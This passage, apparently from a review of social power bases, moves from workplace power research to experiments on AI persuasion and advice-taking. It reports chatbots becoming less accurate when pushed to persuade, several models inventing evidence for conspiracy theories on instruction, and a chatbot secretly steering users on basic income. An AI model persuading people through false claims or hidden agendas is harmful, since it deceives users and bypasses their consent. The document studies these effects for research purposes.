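| Legitimate | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Expert | 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Reward | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Referent | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Coercive | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Every worker divides the same 15 points among the bases of power, so one base's score can rise only if another's falls. A supervisor's legitimate power can therefore seem to have fallen even though a worker feels just as obliged to obey her as before.

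This alone fixes the average correlation between the bases. The total never varies, so its variance is zero, and the variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its parts and the covariances between them. If each of the five bases has variance v, and c is the average covariance between two bases, then:

5v + 20c = 0, so c = −v/4

The average correlation is therefore −0.25, whatever the workers think. Merk, Schlotz and Falter (2017) give the general formula, −1/(k − 1) for k ranked scales, in *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*. They also point out that the covariances between ranked scores and any outcome add up to zero. If expert and referent power correlate positively with job satisfaction in ranked data, at least one other base must correlate negatively with it. Coercion could look harmful in such a study even if it had no effect on satisfaction.

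Ranks also don't show how much power a supervisor has overall. A supervisor whose five bases of power have strengths of 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5 gets the same points as one whose bases have strengths of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

The problem comes from adding up the ranks, not from asking for them. According to *A genetic algorithm for optimal assembly of pairwise forced-choice questionnaires*, newer statistical models can turn such choices into scores that researchers can compare between people. Merk and colleagues add that ranked answers are harder to distort on purpose, which would help with a question as sensitive as why someone obeys the boss. But these models came decades after the early power studies, and Podsakoff and Schriesheim recommended the simpler remedy of asking several questions about each base and having people rate each one separately.

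### Rating each base separately

Hinkin and Schriesheim followed this advice in *Development and Application of New Scales* (1989). They defined each of the five original bases, wrote statements to match, and developed the scales with three samples. Nesler and colleagues then used the scales, with some new reward items, to ask 346 graduate students about the professors they worked for as paid assistants. The students rated each statement from −9 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Legitimate power had the highest average, 5.38, just ahead of expert power at 5.12. Coercive power averaged −1.16, so students tended to disagree slightly that their professor had it.

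Together, the five bases accounted for half of the variation in how far students said they complied with their professor. Legitimate power contributed most, followed by expert power and reward power. Coercive and referent power made no significant contribution of their own. Yet a footnote in the same paper reports a nearly identical analysis in which referent power was significant and reward power was not. Results can change like this when measures of the bases are correlated, because their separate effects are then hard to estimate.

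Some of the overlap may exist only in the students' minds. Nesler and colleagues suggest that people who notice one or two bases of power in someone assume that the person has others. A student who admires his professor's knowledge may agree, without having thought about it before, that she has a right to give him orders. Ranking makes the bases look less related than they are, while rating may make them look more related, so neither method reliably shows how often they occur together in real supervisors.

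Raven and his colleagues took another approach in the Interpersonal Power Inventory, which covers his later subdivisions as well as the main bases. According to *Examining the Relationship Between Leaders' Power Use, Followers' Motivational Outlooks* (Peyton, Zigarmi and Fowler, 2019), respondents recall a time when they were at first reluctant to do what their supervisor asked but did it anyway. They then rate 33 possible reasons for complying, from 1 (definitely not a reason) to 7 (definitely a reason).

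Asking about one occasion is closer to French and Raven's idea of influence than asking what a supervisor is like in general. But respondents only describe times when they complied, so the inventory can't show how often a base fails. If a supervisor threatened ten workers and nine refused, the tenth would still report that the threat worked. The inventory also relies on people knowing why they complied and being willing to admit it. In the experiment with electric shocks, payment raised obedience, but volunteers did not give it as one of their main reasons.

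### What goes with each base

Peyton and colleagues gave the inventory to 1,103 employees of many organizations and asked why they put effort into their jobs. Some reasons were external, such as pay or avoiding punishment. Other reasons were that the work fitted the employee's own goals and values, or that it was interesting. The table shows how each reason correlated with the bases of power.

| Base the supervisor used | Works for external reasons | Works because it fits own values | Works out of interest |
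|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 0.47 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Reward | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Legitimate | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Expert | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Referent | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Informational | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

This is roughly what French and Raven would have expected. The correlations in the first column are the largest but the least surprising, since they mostly show that people whose supervisors use rewards and threats say they work to gain rewards and avoid punishment. The other two columns are more informative, though even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the differences between employees.

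In those columns, employees whose supervisors used rewards were slightly more interested in their work, while those whose supervisors used coercion were slightly less interested. Peyton and colleagues then combined coercion, reward and legitimacy into "hard power" and controlled for how much soft power each supervisor used. Hard power went with less interest (−0.20), although reward and legitimacy had each gone with slightly more when measured separately. Someone who read only the combined result might wrongly conclude that employees are less interested in their work when supervisors use rewards.

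Other studies had similar results for expert and referent power. Nesler and colleagues cite a national survey of American managers in which both were associated with greater satisfaction with supervision. Reiley and Jacobs (2019) surveyed 365 cadets at the U.S. Air Force Academy for *Linking leader power use and performance*. Cadets whose leaders used expert, referent or reward power helped more in ways their duties didn't require, apparently because they were more satisfied and more committed to the organization. The reward result is another reason to be wary of grouping reward with coercion.

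In *Social Power Bases*, Carson, Carson and Roe (1993) used meta-analysis to examine how the bases relate to satisfaction with supervision, job satisfaction and performance. They also tested French and Raven's ideas about how having one base affects a leader's use of the others, and found that a revised model fitted the data better. Meta-analysis evens out chance differences between studies, but it can't remove a fault they all share.

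One such fault is that the same person often rates both the supervisor's power and the outcome. A worker who is fed up with his job may call his boss a bully and his work pointless in one sitting, and the two answers will correlate whether or not she bullies anyone. Peyton and colleagues tried to limit this by varying the instructions and rating scales. They then checked whether a single underlying factor accounted for most of the variation in the answers. The largest factor accounted for 24 percent, and a second, more elaborate check also showed no problem.

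The first check is too lenient for correlations of this size. If mood accounted for 20 percent of the variation in each of two ratings, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.20 between them, about the same as the correlations for expert power in the table. However, there is some evidence against a simple bias of this kind. It would have led employees who were fed up with their supervisors to rate them as both more coercive and less expert, but the correlation between those two ratings was almost zero (−0.03).

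### Poor performance as a cause of coercion

Among the Air Force cadets, coercive and legitimate power were associated with worse performance of assigned duties. Threats and orders might harm performance, but leaders may also have more reason to threaten people who are already doing badly.

In a hypothetical factory, 15 workers make 100 pieces a day and five make 70. The supervisor threatens only the slow workers, who speed up to 80. Every threat has worked, but a survey taken that week would show threatened workers making 20 fewer pieces a day than the others. If a manager stopped the threats because of the survey, output would fall.

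In the cadet study, differences in satisfaction and commitment didn't account for the link between coercion and performance. That fits this explanation, because those differences should have accounted for the link if coercion had hurt performance by making cadets unhappy or less committed. But coercion could do harm in other ways, such as by distracting people, as bullying may have distracted the clothes presser in French and Raven's example.

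Reverse causation may also affect findings about the other bases. A worker who gets a good bonus may decide that his supervisor is competent, and a manager may explain her decisions more fully to staff who already care about the work. By following the same people over time, researchers could see whether the coercion or the poor performance came first.

Having supervisors rate performance would avoid relying on one person to report both the supervisor's power and the subordinate's compliance, but the supervisor's power may bias the ratings. Georgesen and Harris (1998), in *Why's My Boss Always Holding Me Down?*, pooled research on power and performance evaluation and found that as people's power increased, they judged others more harshly and themselves more favorably. If coercive supervisors also have more power, their staff may get worse ratings for the same work.

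### Resistance, compliance and commitment

Falbe and Yukl (1992), in *Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics*, studied particular requests instead of general impressions. They collected people's accounts of attempts to influence them at work, sorted each attempt into one or more of nine tactics, and recorded whether the target resisted, complied or became committed. Compliance here means going along without really wanting to, much like Kelman's surface compliance. A committed target agrees with the request and actively supports it. Open Education Alberta's textbook chapter *What is Influence?* gives figures adapted from the study.

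| Tactic | Share of use | Resistance | Compliance | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspirational appeal (to values or emotions) | 2% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Consultation (asking the target to help plan) | 2% | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| Personal appeal (to friendship or liking) | 7% | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Ingratiation (flattery) | 6% | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| Rational persuasion (facts and arguments) | 54% | 47% | 30% | 23% |
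| Pressure (threats and repeated demands) | 6% | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Coalition (enlisting other people's support) | 3% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| Legitimating (citing rules or authority) | 13% | 44% | 56% | 0% |

The ninth tactic, exchange, is the closest to reward power. Open Education Alberta prints the same figures for exchange as for personal appeals, probably by mistake, but Falbe and Yukl ranked exchange in the middle, well above pressure.

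Pressure produced the most resistance and almost no commitment, as French and Raven expected of coercion. Legitimating produced compliance more often than any other tactic but never produced commitment. Citing a rule isn't the same as having legitimate power, so this result doesn't necessarily put legitimacy among the harsh bases. A supervisor whose workers accept her authority seldom needs to mention it, so the tactic may be most common where legitimacy is already in doubt.

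The figures for rational persuasion may understate the effect of informational power. Arguments met resistance nearly half the time, but people at work use them for all sorts of requests, including poor ones, and some arguments contain no information. Open Education Alberta illustrates the tactic with an experiment in which someone asked to go to the head of the line at a copy machine. Agreement rose from 63 percent to over 90 percent when the person added, "because I have copies to make", a reason that presumably applied to everyone in the line.

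The 90 percent figure for inspirational appeals is also weaker evidence than it looks. These appeals made up only 2 percent of the attempts, which would be ten even in a sample of 500. Memory could also inflate the figure, because the same person reported both the tactic and the outcome. Someone who worked hard on a project may later remember the request as inspiring, while a colleague who refused may remember the same request as pressure.

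People also choose tactics to suit the request. A manager can consult her staff about a new product but may have to press them to work on a holiday, and they would probably be less keen on the holiday work however she asked. Yukl et al. (1996) tested this in *Antecedents of influence outcomes* by measuring the characteristics of the request and the influencer's power. Targets were more likely to become committed when the task was important and enjoyable, and when the influencer had strong referent power. The tactic also had its own effect, so differences between requests don't fully explain the differences between tactics.

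### Satisfaction is not internalization

Yukl (2013), in *Power and Influence in Leadership*, links commitment to Kelman's internalization and writes that the committed person is loyal to the ideas, not to the person who proposed them. The finding about referent power suggests that this isn't always true. A worker may wholeheartedly support a plan because he identifies with his supervisor, and a study that measures only his enthusiasm will count that as commitment.

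Satisfaction is a poorer substitute for internalization. A worker can like his supervisor and still take his helmet off as soon as she drives away. Satisfaction with supervision is also very close to what a questionnaire about referent power measures. We would expect workers who look up to their supervisor to be more satisfied with her, so that correlation is weak evidence of what they do when she is out of sight.

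Peyton and colleagues came closer by asking whether people worked because the job fitted their own values. But someone can value their job as a whole and still think a particular instruction is foolish. The survey also could not show whether people would keep complying after their supervisor left. Companies often replace supervisors, so researchers could ask workers why they follow a particular rule and then count how many still follow it under a successor who never mentions it.

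## Informational power in AI persuasion experiments

A chatbot that argues about politics with a stranger has few bases of power. It can't fine him or pay him, it has no position that obliges him to agree, and he can end the conversation whenever he likes. It can mostly just offer information and arguments. Experiments on AI persuasion therefore isolate informational power better than most workplace studies, where the person who explains a rule can usually enforce it too.

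These experiments also involve little surveillance. Participants give their final opinion on a questionnaire after the conversation, and they face no penalty for disagreeing. But the researchers see the answers, so some participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear.

### Facts, evidence and the effect of each claim

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 large language models could persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes. The researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that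 had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. Another was to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, draw out his views before arguing, or show that people like him agreed. The last of these resembles referent power. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for the basic instruction, a gain of 27 percent. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the participant's views both did worse than the basic instruction.

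Personalization added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it. In others, they had also used details such as age, gender and party to train the model or choose its replies. Even the conversations without personalization were partly tailored to the participant, because every model could respond to what the participant wrote.

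To see whether information explained these differences, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. For each instruction, they averaged the number of claims the model made and the participants' final opinions, then fitted a line through the averages. Its slope was 0.30 points per claim (interval 0.23 to 0.38). On this line, an instruction that led a model to make 20 claims would move people 3 points further than one that led it to make 10.

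Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, the models that made many claims were not simply paired with more open-minded people. But an instruction changes more than the number of claims. A model that presents evidence may also write longer messages or sound more certain, and either could contribute to the slope. The 0.30 points therefore measure how persuasion rose from one instruction to another, not how far one extra sentence would move a particular person.

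### Content or source

People might agree with a chatbot because they consider computers knowledgeable and impartial, which would be closer to expert power. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by removing one part of the conversation at a time. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a chatbot argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by 9.1 points when the researchers warned participants that the chatbot would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 when they presented the conversation as a debate. Neither figure differed reliably from the standard one.

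When instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, the chatbot reduced belief by only 3.8 points. This was the only change that clearly weakened the effect, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points. A warning might therefore make a chatbot a few points less persuasive without the difference being detected in this study.

Labeling a message as AI-written makes little difference to how much it persuades. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages about policies moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Some readers saw a label naming an AI as the author, and others saw one naming a human. Nearly all believed the label, but the two groups' opinions moved by similar amounts. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy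 beliefs*, likewise found that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people took it for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that chatbots succeed "despite being perceived as AI".

The source still matters somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect grew by about 2 points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, although it was 10.7 points even among people with low trust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people warned about a chatbot's political bias found it less persuasive. Such a warning gives people a reason to doubt premises they can't check.

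### AI against debaters and canvassers

If people are persuaded mostly by information, an influencer who can supply more of it should have an advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. In most conversations, the persuader argued for one of ten opinions on British policy.

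| Who did the persuading | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point,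 which could be chance.

The AI wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. People also rated its arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower each, and how well it understood them about 7 points lower.

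Under the limits, the AI made about 25 fewer claims and was 4.2 points less persuasive. That is 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the slope in the 2025 experiments. Perhaps later claims in a conversation add less than earlier ones. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. When Costello and colleagues told their chatbot to be brief, it wrote half as many words and made a third fewer claims, with no detectable loss of persuasion. Someone's belief in a conspiracy may rest on two or three pieces of evidence, and a chatbot that rebuts those would need few other claims.

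Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little to the effect, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Under the third explanation, people would be responding to the number of arguments rather than their content, which is the kind of shortcut Petty and colleagues described. This fits the idea of informational power less well, since the target hasn't really followed the reasoning. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

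The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected over £800,000 for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence, over three times as much.

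The AI's instructions were to explain what a donation achieves, but information may not have been the only reason people donated. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on behaviors such as helping them plan how to donate and encouraging them to build on a small commitment. These ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

### Why earlier studies found no advantage

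*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled earlier comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found almost no difference between them (0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.09). Only seven studies met its strict criteria, with 17,422 participants in total, less than a quarter of the number in the 2025 experiments. Results varied widely between studies. AI may still have persuaded people in these studies, since a difference near zero could mean that AI and humans were equally persuasive.

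Their search ended in May 2025, and the studies used older models, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7. In seven of the 12 comparisons, people read a single message instead of having a conversation, which removes much of AI's advantage in supplying information quickly and answering objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read short texts on ten political issues, and those by GPT-4 moved opinions no more than neutral texts did.

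AI can persuade people on some topics without a conversation. Costello and colleagues found that one message tailored to a person's conspiracy belief had about 79 percent of the effect of a full dialogue. Those messages responded to reasons the person had just given, which is part of what a conversation does.

### What remains months later

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after the conversations. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months after their conversations, with a median of 10 months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5 percent, and could have been zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations,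 participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

French and Raven predicted that change produced by informational power would not depend on surveillance, so these losses don't necessarily contradict them, even though they look bad for the idea that such change lasts. For example, a truck driver who takes his tablets only because his doctor checks will stop when she stops checking. If he takes them because he understood her explanation, he may still stop six months later because he has forgotten it, but his belief might have decayed just as fast if she had been checking.

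Under French and Raven's measure of dependence, an effect that fades over time can look like one that depends on the influencer. Months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants gave both sets of answers after their conversations had ended, when no chatbot could reward or punish them for what they wrote, so the removal of surveillance can't explain the 11-point loss.

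Researchers could separate decay from the effect of surveillance by telling half the participants at the follow-up that their old conversation partner would read their answers. If opinions in both halves were 2 points higher than the control group's, the whole loss would be decay. If they were 8 points higher among those told this and 2 points higher among the rest, 6 points would depend on surveillance.

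The experiments fit the prediction that informational change doesn't need surveillance, but they give little support to the stronger claim that it lasts. People who have internalized an opinion, in Kelman's sense, can still forget why they held it or meet a better argument against it. Psychologists who say that information produces lasting change should say whether they mean that the change persists when the influencer is absent or that it is still there a year later.

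The loss may slow after the first weeks. If 39 percent of the effect carried over from each month to the next, less than 1 percent would remain after five months and almost none after ten. The 14 percent that remained is well above that, perhaps because a few people change their minds permanently while most return to their earlier views. But this calculation combines two studies with different models and issues, and the researchers had not planned the later follow-up.

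Petty and colleagues would expect opinions to last longer when people have thought an argument through. The AI's long, rapid messages left people less time to do this than the debaters' short, slow ones, so the AI's effect might have faded faster. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of that, but the human persuaders' effect was so small by the end that nobody can say with confidence which effect had shrunk proportionally more.

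Other kinds of change have lasted better, at least for two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more intellectually humble, or readier to accept that they could be wrong. Among 400 participants, the gain was the same after 14 days. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgment also lasted two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants. Neither study followed people long enough to rule out the losses that appeared after a month in the political experiments.

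### Repeating the message in ordinary use

If the effect of one conversation fades, a chatbot that people use every day could repeat the message many times. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group had a version with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation on the subject moved another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

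Forty percent of the people whose chatbot had hidden instructions never saw it mention basic income. When it did, the sentences that named the policy came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. People whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings saw its arguments more than twice as often as people with few openings, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills seems to persuade less than an argument someone deliberately considers.

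In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that took a favorable view of it. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60 percent of that shift remained three weeks later. Nobody had the conversation again, so the experiment can't show whether repeated open conversations would keep an opinion from fading.

### More claims, less accuracy

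Some of the changes that made AI more persuasive in the 2025 experiments also made it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another model to check more than 466,000 claims against sources on the web, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

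In another test, the researchers trained a model to predict which of several replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. This raised the open-source models' persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 claims each, and almost 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

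The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims didn't predict persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model producing as many supporting facts as possible may run out of good ones. The inaccuracy would then be a side effect, but the people in the conversations still receive the false claims.

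*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) describes an experiment in which people in the UK who researched political topics with a chatbot learned about as well as those who used a search engine. Chatbots therefore don't inevitably misinform people about politics. But these participants were looking for information, whereas the models in the persuasion experiments were arguing for a side.

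### False claims and consent

French and Raven define power from the target's point of view, so a false claim that convinces someone should count as informational power, just as an empty threat counts as coercion if the target believes it. A driver who believes an invented figure about strokes takes his tablets for the same reason as a driver who believes the true figure.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that false conclusions can be as persuasive as true ones. Across the experiments, nearly 4,000 Americans each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and nearly all of the theories were false. In one experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. Participants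 also rated its arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory.

Correction affected persuasion for and against conspiracy theories differently. When another chatbot told people which claims had been false and why, those whom the AI had talked into a conspiracy theory ended up believing it less than they had at the start. In a later experiment, corrections did not weaken the effect of arguing against the theories. Unlike a truthful influencer, one who has lied cannot safely invite the target to check the claims. However, these corrections came straight after the conversation. Outside an experiment, someone who hears a false claim may never come across the correction, or may hear it only after forgetting where the claim came from.

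False persuasion also had less effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the later experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against a conspiracy theory changed these posts a great deal, but arguments for it changed them very little, even with models that had raised private belief by 16 to 23 points. This is almost the reverse of surface compliance. Perhaps participants were not sure enough of their new belief to risk their reputation on it.

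If a false claim can be informational power, then a target's freedom to disagree doesn't guarantee meaningful consent. Suppose a doctor invents a risk to get a driver to take his tablets. The driver may feel that the decision is entirely his own, because the doctor hasn't threatened or paid him, but he has agreed to the treatment on the basis of a false claim. The harsh and soft bases differ in how free the target feels, and deception doesn't necessarily change that feeling.

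Telling people that they are talking to an AI, or that it wants to persuade them, would let them decide whether to take part, but it wouldn't help them much in judging its claims. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that it had lied. Practice may not help either. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that talking to an AI about false stories reduced belief in them but left people no better, in the long run, at spotting others.

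Consent is weaker still when people don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them, because they can't object to what they don't notice. Users in the basic income experiment knew they were in a study that might expose them to persuasion, but not which topic the chatbot was trying to persuade them about. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other users did, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

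Since targets can't easily protect themselves, much depends on whoever builds and instructs the AI. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to defend. Its ability to argue against conspiracy theories hardly changed. When it did defend one, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, so checking each sentence for accuracy would not have caught the deception.

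Models also differ in which instructions they follow. In the experiment with social media posts, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 argued for the conspiracy theory in 88 to 97 percent of the conversations where they were instructed to. GPT-5.2 did so in 21 percent, and more often argued against it.

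## Expert power and the other bases AI might hold

A person who can't judge whether an AI's claims are true may still act on them because he thinks the AI knows more than he does. To study this kind of expert power, researchers usually pose a question with a correct answer, let people make an estimate, show them advice and see how far they move. Their standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

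weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a city official expects 200 applications for a grant. An AI forecasts 300, and she changes her estimate to 240. Her estimate has moved 40 applications across a gap of 100, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its forecast. The measure becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the AI had forecast 202 and she had moved to 206 for an unrelated reason, the weight would be 3.

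Weight of advice measures how far a person shifts her estimate toward the advice she receives, but it doesn't show which base of power influenced her. She may have found the AI's reasons convincing, thought that it is usually right, or known that her boss expects her to use it. Advice without reasons is a purer test of expert power.

### Company AI, personal AI and a human expert

In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people play city managers as part of a university course. In each round, participants read some facts, made a forecast, saw an adviser's number and made a final forecast. The adviser was labelled as the city's own AI system (the "company AI" in the table), an outside AI assistant or a human professional, but the researchers had written every number beforehand.

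| Source of the advice | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Company AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

The company AI ranks first on pooled weight and last on average weight. The average counts every participant equally. The pooled weight is the single number that best fits all the changes at once, and it counts each round by the square of the gap between the first forecast and the advice. If a participant moves 2 units toward advice that is 10 units away, then 80 units toward advice that is 100 units away, the two weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.5, but the pooled weight is 0.79. The company AI's high pooled weight may therefore come from rounds in which its advice was far from people's first forecasts.

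None of the differences between the averages was statistically reliable, and the intervals for the pooled weights overlap heavily. Each source also came with different forecasting problems, always in the same order. The experiment gives no good reason to think that people defer more or less to AI than to a human expert.

When participants saw numbers from both AIs, they put a weight of 0.37 on the company AI, 0.28 on the personal AI and 0.35 on their own first forecast. In later rounds, they had to type a code to see the personal AI's number. They obtained it in 51 percent of rounds when they had ten seconds to type four characters, but in only 20 percent when they had eight seconds to type ten. Part of this drop came from people who tried and failed. But 20 of the 69 participants never obtained the number in any of the ten rounds that required a code. An adviser's influence depends on how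 often people consult it as well as how much they trust it. If someone gives an AI a weight of 0.28 but looks at its advice only half the time, its average weight in their decisions is 0.14.

### Following more without judging better

A high weight of advice helps the user only if the advice is good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behavior. Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, of which seven reported that an intervention improved it, five reported that an intervention made it worse, and six reported no clear effect.

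Giving people more information about how an AI reached its answer might turn blind trust into informed agreement. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant looked at 16 listings, with photos and specifications, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. An AI gave its verdict on every car and was right for 75 percent of them. The simplest display showed only this verdict. The most detailed display also showed the AI's separate verdicts from the photos alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each verdict.

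People who saw the richest display were more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right, than those who saw the plainest. They followed correct advice 77.4 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent, and overrode wrong advice 35.4 percent of the time, compared with 43.8 percent.

This still improved their decisions, from 61.8 percent correct to 66.9 percent, because the AI was right more often than they were. Someone who accepted every AI verdict would have scored 75 percent. If people responded the same way to a worse AI, the richest display would do more harm than good once the AI's accuracy fell below about 47 percent.

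When the two separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 percent and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 percent. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases. Both verdicts came from the same model, but participants seem to have treated them as coming from two independent sources.

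Panels of AI advisers can have a similar effect. In Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), 348 people predicted things like a stranger's income or whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70 percent of the time. Small panels helped people more than a single AI did, but strong agreement within a panel led people to rely on it too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

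People often reject AI advice, especially once they have made up their own minds. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone, the person adopted its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. People could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they mostly kept their own answers. Because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, this reduced their overall accuracy.

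### The user's own expertise

Expert power depends on a gap in knowledge, so it should be weaker over people who think they know the subject well. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. On the last two, the AI always recommended an option the participant hadn't chosen. Among people who had received advice on every decision, those who rated their own financial skill highest accepted this recommendation 38.2 percent of the time, compared with 73.4 percent for the rest.

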